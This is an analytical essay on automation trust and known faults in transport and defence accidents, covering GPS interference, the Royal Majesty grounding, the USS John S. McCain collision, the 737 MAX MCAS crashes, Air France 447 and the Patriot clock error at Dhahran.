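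UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the NTSB found that jamming was a factor, which goes beyond the preliminary findings. It also gives a possible reason for the jamming. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, says some of them involve spoofing. The Army put powerful jammers around the edge of the range to keep the false signals from misleading civil aircraft.

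The jamming is a reasonable compensation if one considers only spoofing, because a crew will notice a missing position more easily than a false one. But it also deprives aircraft that might never have received the false signals of GPS, including the altitude that look-ahead terrain warnings need. If these jammers affected the King Air, people on the range accepted a new risk that fell on the people in the aircraft.

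In July, the Department of the Interior and the Forest Service issued a safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), telling pilots to check for test notices before every flight and keep track of minimum safe altitudes. They also reminded pilots that they can ask controllers to have a test stopped when lives depend on a flight. The King Air's pilots had received notice of the jamming, so notices may not help much unless crews also plan how to fly the route without GPS.

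### Desensitised pilots or a manageable risk

Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told Hunt that the real danger was that false warnings were "becoming normalized", and he feared that pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems, though he said passengers needn't worry about their safety. Benoit Figuet, whose company SkAI Data Services tracks interference and supplied OPSGROUP's flight counts, said the problem had to be fixed but called the risk manageable and didn't want to cause panic.

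Figuet's view has some support. Spoofing has affected a great many flights, most crews on the affected routes expect it, and few accidents have been connected with it. Aleksi Kuosmanen, Finnair's chief flight instructor, described interference as a daily nuisance that pilots were used to, though he didn't want it to become normal.

The clearest exception is the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Near Grozny the pilots lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings, and they twice failed to land in fog. President Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, of the Royal Institute of Navigation, both think the aircraft would have landed at Grozny if there had been no GPS interference. The interference probably mattered, but the crash is little evidence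 about desensitisation, because the crew lost a way to land and there is no sign that they ignored a genuine warning.

The low number of accidents is also weak evidence against Hay's fear. If one flight in a million receives a genuine terrain warning that the crew must obey to survive, then with 900 affected flights a day, one of them would receive such a warning about every three years. Crews on those flights could have stopped obeying terrain warnings altogether, and it might be years before an accident resulted. Those pilots could also carry the habit to their other flights, where a genuine warning is just as likely and a false one is rare.

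A better test would measure how quickly pilots respond to basic warnings, which spoofing doesn't affect. Airlines could take the response times from flight recorders and compare crews who often fly through spoofing with crews who seldom do. Hay would have less reason to worry if the first group were no slower, and airlines would learn of any slowdown before an accident investigation found it.

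## Two ship accidents and what the crews had come to rely on

Accident investigators sometimes uncover habits that nobody reported because they hadn't seemed to be a problem. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its officers, who relied heavily on their automation, had navigated by a wrong position for more than a day. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker while its crew tried to regain control of the rudder. Its captain distrusted the ship's automation, and the mode he chose instead had a drawback that the people on the bridge don't seem to have understood.

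### How the Royal Majesty went off course

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot was in a mode that follows a planned track and corrects for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable separated from its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The failure then went unnoticed for three reasons:

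1. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed since the last known one. The estimate didn't allow for wind or current pushing the ship sideways.
2. The receiver went on sending these positions to the autopilot under its usual GPS label. It also marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. STN Atlas expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or a position that had stopped changing.
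3. As a safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and would sound an alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the receiver's position. But both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent.

Over the next 33 hours, wind and current carried the ship about 17 nautical miles west of its track. The drift averaged only about half a knot, equivalent to steering 1.5 degrees off course at the ship's average speed. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its track throughout. The ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

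### The checks that should have caught the error

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second burst of chirps, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the installer hadn't connected a louder external alarm. But the officers read coordinates from it every hour to plot on a paper chart, so they must have looked at the screen about 30 times while it displayed the letters. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them.

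One reason may be that the letters had appeared many times before, during brief losses of good GPS data that the crew called "chopping". These usually lasted a few minutes, made the radar map jump around and set off the autopilot's position alarm. The officers had learned by trial and error that switching the autopilot to a simpler mode before acknowledging the alarm kept the map usable until GPS recovered. The workaround was sensible, but it gave them practice only with GPS failures that came with a loud alarm. The NTSB suggests that they came to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver's own status. Wiener and Curry had called this pattern a primary/backup inversion in 1980.

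The company had also tried to fix the chopping by moving the antenna in February 1995 from the radar mast to a place with a clearer view of the sky. The crew complained much less after that, but the cable now lay exposed on the bridge roof, where crew members walked and painted. Investigators couldn't determine whether somebody had tripped over it or damaged it during maintenance. If so, the fix for a brief, noticeable failure contributed to a lasting one that was easy to miss, completing a discovery-compensation cycle in about four months.

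The ship's second source of position was Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. The navigator compared it with GPS at about 12:30 on the first day, some 20 minutes before the cable separated, and the two agreed to within about a mile. The second officer said he used Loran-C only if GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last evening and again found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe, because by 19:20 the ship was passing a buoy 15 miles from the one he thought he was passing. There was no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

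The master required officers to plot the ship's position every hour, but they plotted GPS positions, so the paper chart repeated the error on the radar map. A company circular instructed officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify a method. No written rule required them to compare GPS with another source, so using GPS alone was not a clear case of practical drift.

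Buoys gave the officers another chance to check the ship's position. The master asked the chief officer three times whether he had seen the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 a radar target appeared roughly when and where the chief officer expected that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. He told the master that he had detected the entrance buoy on radar, but didn't mention the glare.

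The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never found the next buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar would have shown Nantucket at a twelve-mile range, but he had it set to six.

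The depth sounder could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning. The officers normally set its alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. In port they set the alarm to zero so that it wouldn't sound constantly, and investigators found it still at zero after the accident.

### Whether good performance weakened the checks

The NTSB thought the officers may have considered a second source unnecessary because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. (The ship had been in service for only about three.) This explanation is plausible for the chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on board. Comparing GPS with Loran-C would nearly always have shown that GPS was working. Loran-C was also less accurate near Bermuda, so a small disagreement would have looked like a fault in the backup. An officer could easily conclude that there was no point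 in checking GPS against Loran-C, even though Loran-C was accurate enough to reveal a 15-mile error.

Personal experience with GPS on this ship explains much less about the second officer, who had joined on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for about three weeks. He learned the system by reading manuals, watching the other officers and using the equipment under their supervision, without a formal course or exam. If the equipment's years of good performance shaped his habits, they did so mainly through his colleagues.

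Trust doesn't explain every missed check either. The crew may have just forgotten to change the depth alarm from zero, as a crew that distrusted GPS could also have done. Trust also doesn't fully explain why the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he hadn't. He may have been confident that the buoy was there, or reluctant to admit that he had missed it.

### The John S. McCain's steering modes

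The McCain's crew could control the ship from several touch-screen stations. On the bridge, the helmsman sat next to a second station, the lee helm, that could take over the steering, the throttles or both. Another station near the stern, called aft steering, could take the rudder in an emergency. The crew could steer in three kinds of mode:

- In automatic mode, the computer steered.
- In computer-assisted mode, a sailor moved the rudder with the computer's help.
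- In backup manual mode, a sailor steered without some of the automated functions, and another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement.

The last feature was the important drawback. According to the maritime news site gCaptain, investigators concluded that backup manual mode removed a safeguard against accidentally transferring steering.

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had reasons to prefer backup manual mode anyway. According to another gCaptain article, he had trouble with the system almost from its installation a year earlier. It constantly reported steering problems, most of them false alarms, and by March 2017 his engineers were calling it "unstable". Sanchez came to distrust it, especially for delicate operations, and often ordered the backup mode. Naval Technology gives a compatible reason, that the crew wanted more intuitive control.

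### How the crew lost track of the steering

On 21 August 2017 the McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* records that at 04:36 the captain ordered a change from automatic to backup manual steering. At 05:19, in the busy Singapore Strait, he noticed the helmsman struggling to hold the course and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the crew to move throttle control to the lee helm and leave steering control where it was, but they moved both without realising it.

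| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm took the steering. The rudder moved to the centre, although the helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right against a current. |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm took control of the port (left) propeller. |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reported a loss of steering. The tanker Alnic MC was about 580 yards away. |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm took control of the starboard (right) propeller but didn't link the two throttles. |
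| 05:22:07 | After an order to slow down, only the port propeller slowed. |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering took over the rudder. |
| 05:23:16 | The helmsman took the steering back. |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helm matched the throttles. |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering took over again, in the fifth transfer of steering. |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow struck the McCain. |

Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* notes that the ship never lost steering or propulsion to a mechanical fault. It adds that the attempt to recover made things worse. The sailor at the aft steering console took control without noticing that the console already had an order for 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left.

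The accidental transfer started the turn, but most of the turn came after the throttles became mismatched. The ship was heading 230 degrees before the transfer. It had turned about 14 degrees to the left by the time of the mismatch, and it turned another 39 degrees before the collision. The safeguard would probably have prevented the initial confusion, and without it the captain might not have ordered the ship to slow down. But once the crew believed they had lost steering, the unlinked throttles and the left rudder caused much of the turn.

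Better knowledge of the console might have ended the confusion in time. The US Navy found that several bridge watchstanders didn't know the basics of transferring steering and thrust. Some sailors who handled the steering were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a considerably different system. The senior officer responsible for training standards didn't understand the transfer procedure either. Singapore's investigators reached a similar conclusion, according to Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*.

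### Back to physical throttles

The investigators recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. This would restore the safeguard, but it wouldn't fix the false alarms that had led Sanchez to avoid the computer. A crew still getting those alarms might go back to the old workaround, or obey the rule and steer with a system they didn't trust.

The Navy also decided to change the controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (August 2019) reported that destroyers would begin returning to a physical throttle and a traditional helm within 18 to 24 months. Naval Sea Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's ships and equipment, had surveyed the fleet and found that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

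This preference makes sense because a sailor can feel and see when one physical throttle is further forward than the other. According to investigators quoted by Task & Purpose, the McCain's on-screen throttles gave the lee helmsman no such tactile feedback when they were unlinked and mismatched. The investigators also concluded that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

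The survey is weaker evidence that the change would prevent accidents, because it measured sailors' preferences rather than their performance. It was also conducted after a fatal collision, when many people would have been suspicious of touch screens. Physical throttles also wouldn't by themselves stop another station from taking over the steering. A simulator trial could compare how quickly crews notice mismatched throttles with each design and how often they make other errors.

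### Overtrust and distrust

The accident reports only partly support each of two claims: that one crew had stopped checking a system that seemed sound, and that the other had settled on a mode whose side effects it didn't know.

For the Royal Majesty, the evidence that the officers missed the error is very strong. A log on the bridge recorded when the GPS data became invalid, and tests after the accident reproduced the failure. The evidence that they had "stopped" checking is weaker, because nobody recorded how often they compared GPS with Loran-C in 1992, and they may never have done it much. That description also leaves out that the officers knew GPS could fail and had a routine for it, but the routine depended on an alarm that this failure didn't trigger.

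Official investigations established that the McCain's crew was using backup manual mode and didn't understand how steering could move between stations. gCaptain reported that the captain habitually chose this mode because he distrusted the computer, but the US Navy report gives no reason for his order at 04:36 and says that all navigation and propulsion equipment was working properly that morning. The Navy report puts much more weight on training and on the captain's decisions, such as waiting, against other officers' advice, to station a larger and more specialised team for entering port. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and lists the steering mode only as a contributing factor.

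If gCaptain's account is right, Sanchez had good reason for his distrust. His mistake was not knowing enough about the alternative. Someone who stops using an unreliable function should find out what else they will lose, but few people on the McCain could have told Sanchez.

### Hindsight and missing denominators

Investigators know how a voyage ended, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. Suppose the Royal Majesty's chief officer thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the ship was far off its track. Suppose also that a radar target would appear where he expected the entrance buoy 95% of the time if the ship was on track, and 5% of the time, by coincidence, if it was far off. Seeing the target should then have lowered his estimate to about one in 19,000. He should still have told the master that he hadn't identified the buoy by eye, but he had good reason to feel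 reassured.

The second officer has less of an excuse. If his estimate also started at one in 1,000, and an officer on the right track would miss the next buoy 5% of the time, failing to find it should have raised that estimate to about one in 50. That was easily enough to justify checking the Loran-C, even before the lookouts reported lights that shouldn't have been there. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that we can criticise a decision using only what the person knew at the time.

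The NTSB did this in at least one case. Nearly two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 16 miles west of the traffic lanes. The investigators thought it was reasonable for the second officer not to answer, because the call wasn't urgent and the position was far from where he believed his ship to be. Other judgements in the report are harder to assess. For example, the investigators concluded that a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have exposed the flaws in the bridge system, but such flaws are much easier to find after an accident, when people know where to look.

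Accident reports also rarely record how common a habit is on ships that arrive safely, and the same gap exists for radar-assisted collisions. STN Atlas had sold 14 systems of the Royal Majesty's type to owners of passenger ships, and about 130 of an earlier model. We can't tell from those figures how many were connected to a receiver that could switch silently to dead reckoning, or how many officers plotted only GPS positions. If nine in ten officers plotted only GPS positions, it would hardly be surprising to find the same habit on the ship that grounded.

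Investigators can still explain a particular accident. A proper comparison with Loran-C would very likely have saved the Royal Majesty, regardless of how many other ships did without one. But we can't tell from the grounding how much risk an officer takes by skipping the comparison. The NTSB cites a study in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine casualties. To work out how much this raises the risk, we would also need to know how common it is among crews that have no accidents.

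Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a harmless steering failure in which the chief engineer found a control error and returned steering to the bridge within about a minute of the crew noticing the loss. To estimate how dangerous backup manual mode was, the Navy would need to count such recoveries on destroyers like the McCain and the hours their crews spent in that mode without an accidental transfer.

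## Aircraft and missile accidents in which the fault was already known

The officers of the Royal Majesty didn't know that their antenna cable had come loose, but in the accidents below, somebody had already met the fault or measured its effects. One explanation of why this knowledge didn't prevent the accidents is that when a crew copes with a fault and arrives safely, people feel little pressure to repair it, and the next crew gets the same fault without learning how the last one coped. Physicians unknowingly hid the flaw in their drug pumps in a similar way, by treating its effects so well that they didn't suspect the device. The explanation fits the loss of Lion Air flight 610 closely and Air France 447 in part, but it hardly fits the failure of the Patriot missile battery at Dhahran.

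### The flight before Lion Air 610

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS that lowered the nose when the aircraft seemed about to stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that vane read far too high, the following could happen:

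1. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pulled back on the control column and used a thumb switch to drive the stabiliser back.
3. A few seconds after he released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, because the vane still read too high.
4. This continued until the pilots turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, or lost control. With the motor off, they had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit.

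Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, told the victims' families that the lack of guidance had made it harder for crews to respond. KNKT also said that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect".

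In October 2018, technicians in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. Fear of Landing's *Lion Air flight 610* (2021) reports that a repair had left this sensor 21 degrees out of alignment. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reports that the pilots switched the system off and flew on manually. An extra pilot was riding in the cockpit and may have helped them work out what to do.

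After landing, the crew reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but not that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that they had turned off its motor. Technicians worked on the equipment behind the reported symptoms and released the aircraft. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes the defect entry as incomplete and notes that nobody had corrected the fault. The aircraft took off the next morning, 29 October, as Lion Air 610. Its pilots struggled with the same fault but didn't use the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

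The next crew most needed to know that turning off the stabiliser motor had ended the trouble, but the pilots who had landed didn't pass this on. They did report a defect, and technicians worked on it that night, so the safe landing did little to reduce the pressure to repair the aircraft. Its main effect was to leave the technicians with a poor description of what needed repair.

The pilots weren't entirely to blame for that description. According to The Jakarta Post, KNKT found that Boeing hadn't developed the error indicator correctly, so the crew couldn't document the error. Without an alert that the two vanes disagreed, they had no obvious reason to name the sensor, though they did know which switches they had used. Fear of Landing describes a wider problem at Lion Air, where pilots logged faults carelessly and technicians were slow to fix them or deferred the work to other airports.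 A vague entry may therefore not have seemed unusual to the people who read it.

### Why the cutout switches didn't save Ethiopian 302

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA tried to make sure every 737 MAX crew knew how to compensate for the fault. Boeing sent airlines two updates, which included reminders that emergency procedures for such situations already existed, according to Fortune (2018). In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If the stabiliser moved without a command, pilots were to control the aircraft with the column and electric trim, and turn off the stabiliser's motor if the movement continued.

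On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of another 737 MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 moved the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position. They had also left the engines at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was flying very fast.

These conditions made the hand wheel nearly useless. Air presses harder on the stabiliser at high speed, and the pilots added to the load by pulling back on the column to hold the nose up. They tried the wheel but couldn't move it enough. The motor then came back on, apparently because they wanted the electric trim, but they used it only briefly. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

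Whether the prescribed workaround succeeded therefore depended on the order of the steps and the aircraft's speed. Pilots who first used the thumb switch to bring the stabiliser close to its proper position could then turn off the motor and continue flying. The FAA's directive mentioned using the electric trim before moving the switches, but the Ethiopian crew had to recognise the importance of this within seconds, while a false stall warning shook the captain's column and the airspeed displays disagreed. The safe flight to Jakarta had shown that the switches could work, but had not revealed the conditions under which they would be ineffective.

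Investigators still disagree about the accident. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading, and describes the activation as unrecoverable. The American NTSB agrees that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, but it found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and it objected that the Ethiopian report omitted its evidence for this. It also called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had given the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

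If the NTSB is right on both points, Ethiopian 302 is a poor example of people compensating for a fault without telling others about it. In that case, no earlier crew had coped with this broken vane and failed to report it, and Boeing had told the airline about MCAS. The NTSB's objection weakens the claim that nobody had told the airline, but it doesn't show that the written instructions were enough, because the pilots may not have practised using them.

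The part of the explanation about pressure to repair fits the 737 MAX better. Airlines could keep flying the plane after the first crash because the FAA and Boeing expected pilots to follow a procedure to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. The procedure made a repair seem less urgent, though some pressure remained, since Boeing was working on new software. It also relied on pilots responding quickly and correctly to a confusing failure, the kind of assumption KNKT later criticised in the original design.

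After the second crash, regulators grounded the fleet for about 20 months. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* says the redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only if they agree. It can act only once in response to an erroneous reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These limits protect the crew if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but a disagreement is enough to keep MCAS off.

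### Airspeed losses before Air France 447

The fault in the 737 MAX had already caused one widely known accident when it brought down a second aircraft. On Airbus A330s and A340s, airspeed indications had failed many times without harm before Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes the flight and the events that preceded it.

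An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. Its computers calculate airspeed from the difference between the pressure in each tube and the pressure of the still air outside. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then falls towards the outside pressure, and the indicated speed drops. BEA gives an example in which the indicated speed would drop from 272 knots to 97. The ice usually clears in a minute or two.

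Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected because the measured airspeeds no longer matched, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and one of the two copilots raised the nose. The aircraft climbed above 37,500 feet and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

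The loss of airspeed readings didn't make this inevitable. BEA simulated the aircraft without the copilot's inputs and found that it would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude.

BEA also studied 13 earlier events in which crews lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. These crews mostly held the nose where it was or descended. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by about 1,000 feet. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits.

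The crews had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but BEA found no sign that any of them had applied it. The procedure required them to turn off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors (bars on the display that show the pilot which way to steer), and then to set known values for pitch and thrust. If the safety of the flight was in doubt, they had to take the first steps from memory. The crews had instead succeeded by disturbing the aircraft as little as possible and waiting for the readings to return. This illustrates the difference that Hollnagel and Dekker describe between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it.

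None of the 13 earlier crews had turned off the flight directors, and neither did the crew of flight 447. The omission had been harmless on the earlier flights, but it may have mattered on this one. The flight directors' bars disappear when the airspeed readings disagree and return when two of them match again, even if both are wrong. On flight 447 the bars came back several times, and for about ten seconds they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The recordings can't show whether the copilot was following them.

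### A procedure for a different emergency

BEA compared reports and statements from other crews who had faced similar conditions in 17 events and found that they seldom used the unreliable airspeed procedure. Some had trouble choosing a procedure because so many warnings had appeared. Others thought "unreliable airspeed" meant that they doubted their speed readings, whereas they were certain the readings were wrong.

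In September 2008, Air France asked Airbus whether the procedure suited the incidents its crews were reporting. Airbus recommended following it, but said pilots should perform the memory steps only if safety was compromised, which it said was not the case in cruise. Pilots therefore also had to judge how dangerous the situation was before they knew which part of the procedure applied.

Air France trained its pilots for unreliable airspeed, and all three pilots of flight 447 had done the simulator exercise within the previous 15 months. But the exercise differed from what they faced over the Atlantic.

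| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Flight controls | Normal, with protection against stalling | Alternate law, without it |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, failure messages and stall warnings |

Air France had set the exercise at take-off because a failure near the ground leaves the least room for error, which is a sensible reason if pilots can practise only one case. However, pilots told the BEA that the exercise caused little or no surprise and that they expected to perform the emergency steps. The crew of flight 447 had to recognise that the steps applied, which the exercise had not tested.

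Earlier crews' experience may also have encouraged the wrong attitude to stall warnings. Nine of the 13 events that BEA studied included a stall warning, and many of the crews who gave accounts tended to think it didn't fit their situation. In November 2008, Air France sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note about six airspeed incidents. It said that crews had reported no feeling of approaching a stall "despite the activation of the stall warning", and it didn't repeat the unreliable airspeed procedure. But BEA could explain all the warnings it studied. The aircraft were in alternate law, at cruising speed and in turbulence, and their angle of attack had exceeded the warning threshold. It would have been natural but dangerous for a pilot to conclude that these warnings were false, though there is no evidence that the pilots of flight 447 had done so.

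The stall warning can also stop while an aircraft is still stalled. If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stops. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow to move the vanes that measure the angle properly. On flight 447 the warning stopped and restarted several times during the stall, so its silence was not a reliable sign of recovery for the crew.

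### Why the repair seemed less urgent

The existence of a procedure affected how seriously Airbus and regulators treated the iced probes. Airbus classified a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as "major", the second of four severity levels, on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise that iced or waterlogged probes could explain. Each time, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed and kept the classification.

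A "major" classification didn't oblige Airbus to notify the European regulator, EASA. From November 2005 until September 2008, EASA heard of no further cases on these aircraft. The director of a small airline, Air Caraïbes, then wrote to the French authorities about two incidents on its A330s, and they forwarded his letter to EASA. EASA reviewed the problem with Airbus and decided in March 2009 that it didn't need to make airlines change their probes.

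A compensating procedure can therefore reduce the pressure to repair a fault even if crews don't use it. Airbus counted on a procedure that none of the 13 crews BEA studied seems to have applied, and because those crews landed safely, the omission was easy to miss. When Air France examined flight recordings from some of its incidents, it checked that the pilots had kept control of the flight path, which doesn't show whether they followed the procedure. In autumn 2008, based partly on interviews with the pilots, it concluded that the incidents posed no immediate danger.

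By December 2008, Airbus had counted 17 cases of temporarily blocked probes on its long-range aircraft since 2003, all of which ended safely. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if one such event in 20 ended in a loss of control, there would be a 42% chance of 17 safe outcomes in a row. The 17 cases were enough to rule out a very high risk, but not to show that the next crew would cope.

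Air France's records of the problem were also incomplete. Its pilots filed nine safety reports about unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009. After the accident, the airline searched its flight recordings and found six more incidents that pilots had not described in safety reports. The captains had written maintenance entries for these flights, but the entries described the characteristic symptoms only partly or not at all. As with the Lion Air log, the crews' entries left out useful information that was in the flight recordings.

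This explanation fits the case poorly, because Air France hadn't forgotten about the probes. It asked Airbus for a solution several times from September 2008. Airbus at first thought a newer probe from the French company Thales was unlikely to help with ice crystals. In April 2009, after Thales had run tests, Airbus told Air France that the newer probe seemed significantly better and offered a trial in service. Air France instead decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet.

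The first new probes reached Air France on 26 May, six days before the accident, and technicians modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed still had the older type. Air France's safety meeting had stopped monitoring the incidents on 19 May, after the decision to replace the probes but before technicians had replaced any. In this case the planned replacement probably did more than the crews' success to make the problem seem settled.

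Air Caraïbes had been quicker than Air France, and its director decided to change the probes on all its A330s after two incidents. His decision shows that harmless incidents don't have to reduce the pressure for a repair, although he might have decided differently with a fleet as large as Air France's. Newer probes might not have saved flight 447, since no available type could completely prevent icing.

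### The clock error in the Patriot

The US Army already had a repair on the way when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the nearby air base but never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a small error in how the system's computer calculated time.

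After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the missile should appear next. It then searched only that area, called the range gate. The clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds.

The conversion requires the number 0.1, which a computer can't store exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot's registers, which held numbers during calculations, were 24 bits long. If one bit recorded the sign, 23 were left for the fraction, and the largest number of units that fitted into 0.1 was 838,860:

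exact value: 0.1 = 838,860.8 / 8,388,608

stored value: 838,860 / 8,388,608

error per tick: 0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The battery had been running for over 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, which makes the total error about 0.34 seconds. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
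|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column assumes a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as approximately 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either speed gives a shift at 100 hours far greater than 137 metres, which was enough to move the gate by 50% and stop the Patriot from tracking a Scud.

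### A warning without a number

Israeli forces had found the problem two weeks earlier. They attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the data, which showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly, and this made the fault harder to discover.

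The Project Office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. It didn't define "very long", because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The battery at Dhahran must have been running since about 21 February. The new software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack, because transport took time in a war zone.

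The failure at Dhahran lay in the instructions for the days before the corrected software arrived. The Israelis had discovered the clock error and passed on their data, and programmers corrected the software within five days. Unreported workarounds explain little of the failure, because the crew hadn't learned to cope with the error.

Frequent moves may have hidden the flaw earlier, though. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, operating for only a few hours in one place so that the enemy wouldn't find it. If a crew shut the computer down before each move, the clock went back to zero. After three hours, the range gate would have shifted by only about 21 metres for a Scud, and by less for the much slower aircraft and cruise missiles that the system was meant to track. Moving often would therefore have kept the clock error small, although nobody intended it to. When the Army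 put its batteries in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia, nobody had a reason to think that this removed a protection.

The Army could have worked out a useful warning with simple arithmetic. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20% after eight hours meant 50% after 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift no higher than about 20% and taken the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. GAO found that Army officials never used the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could safely run.

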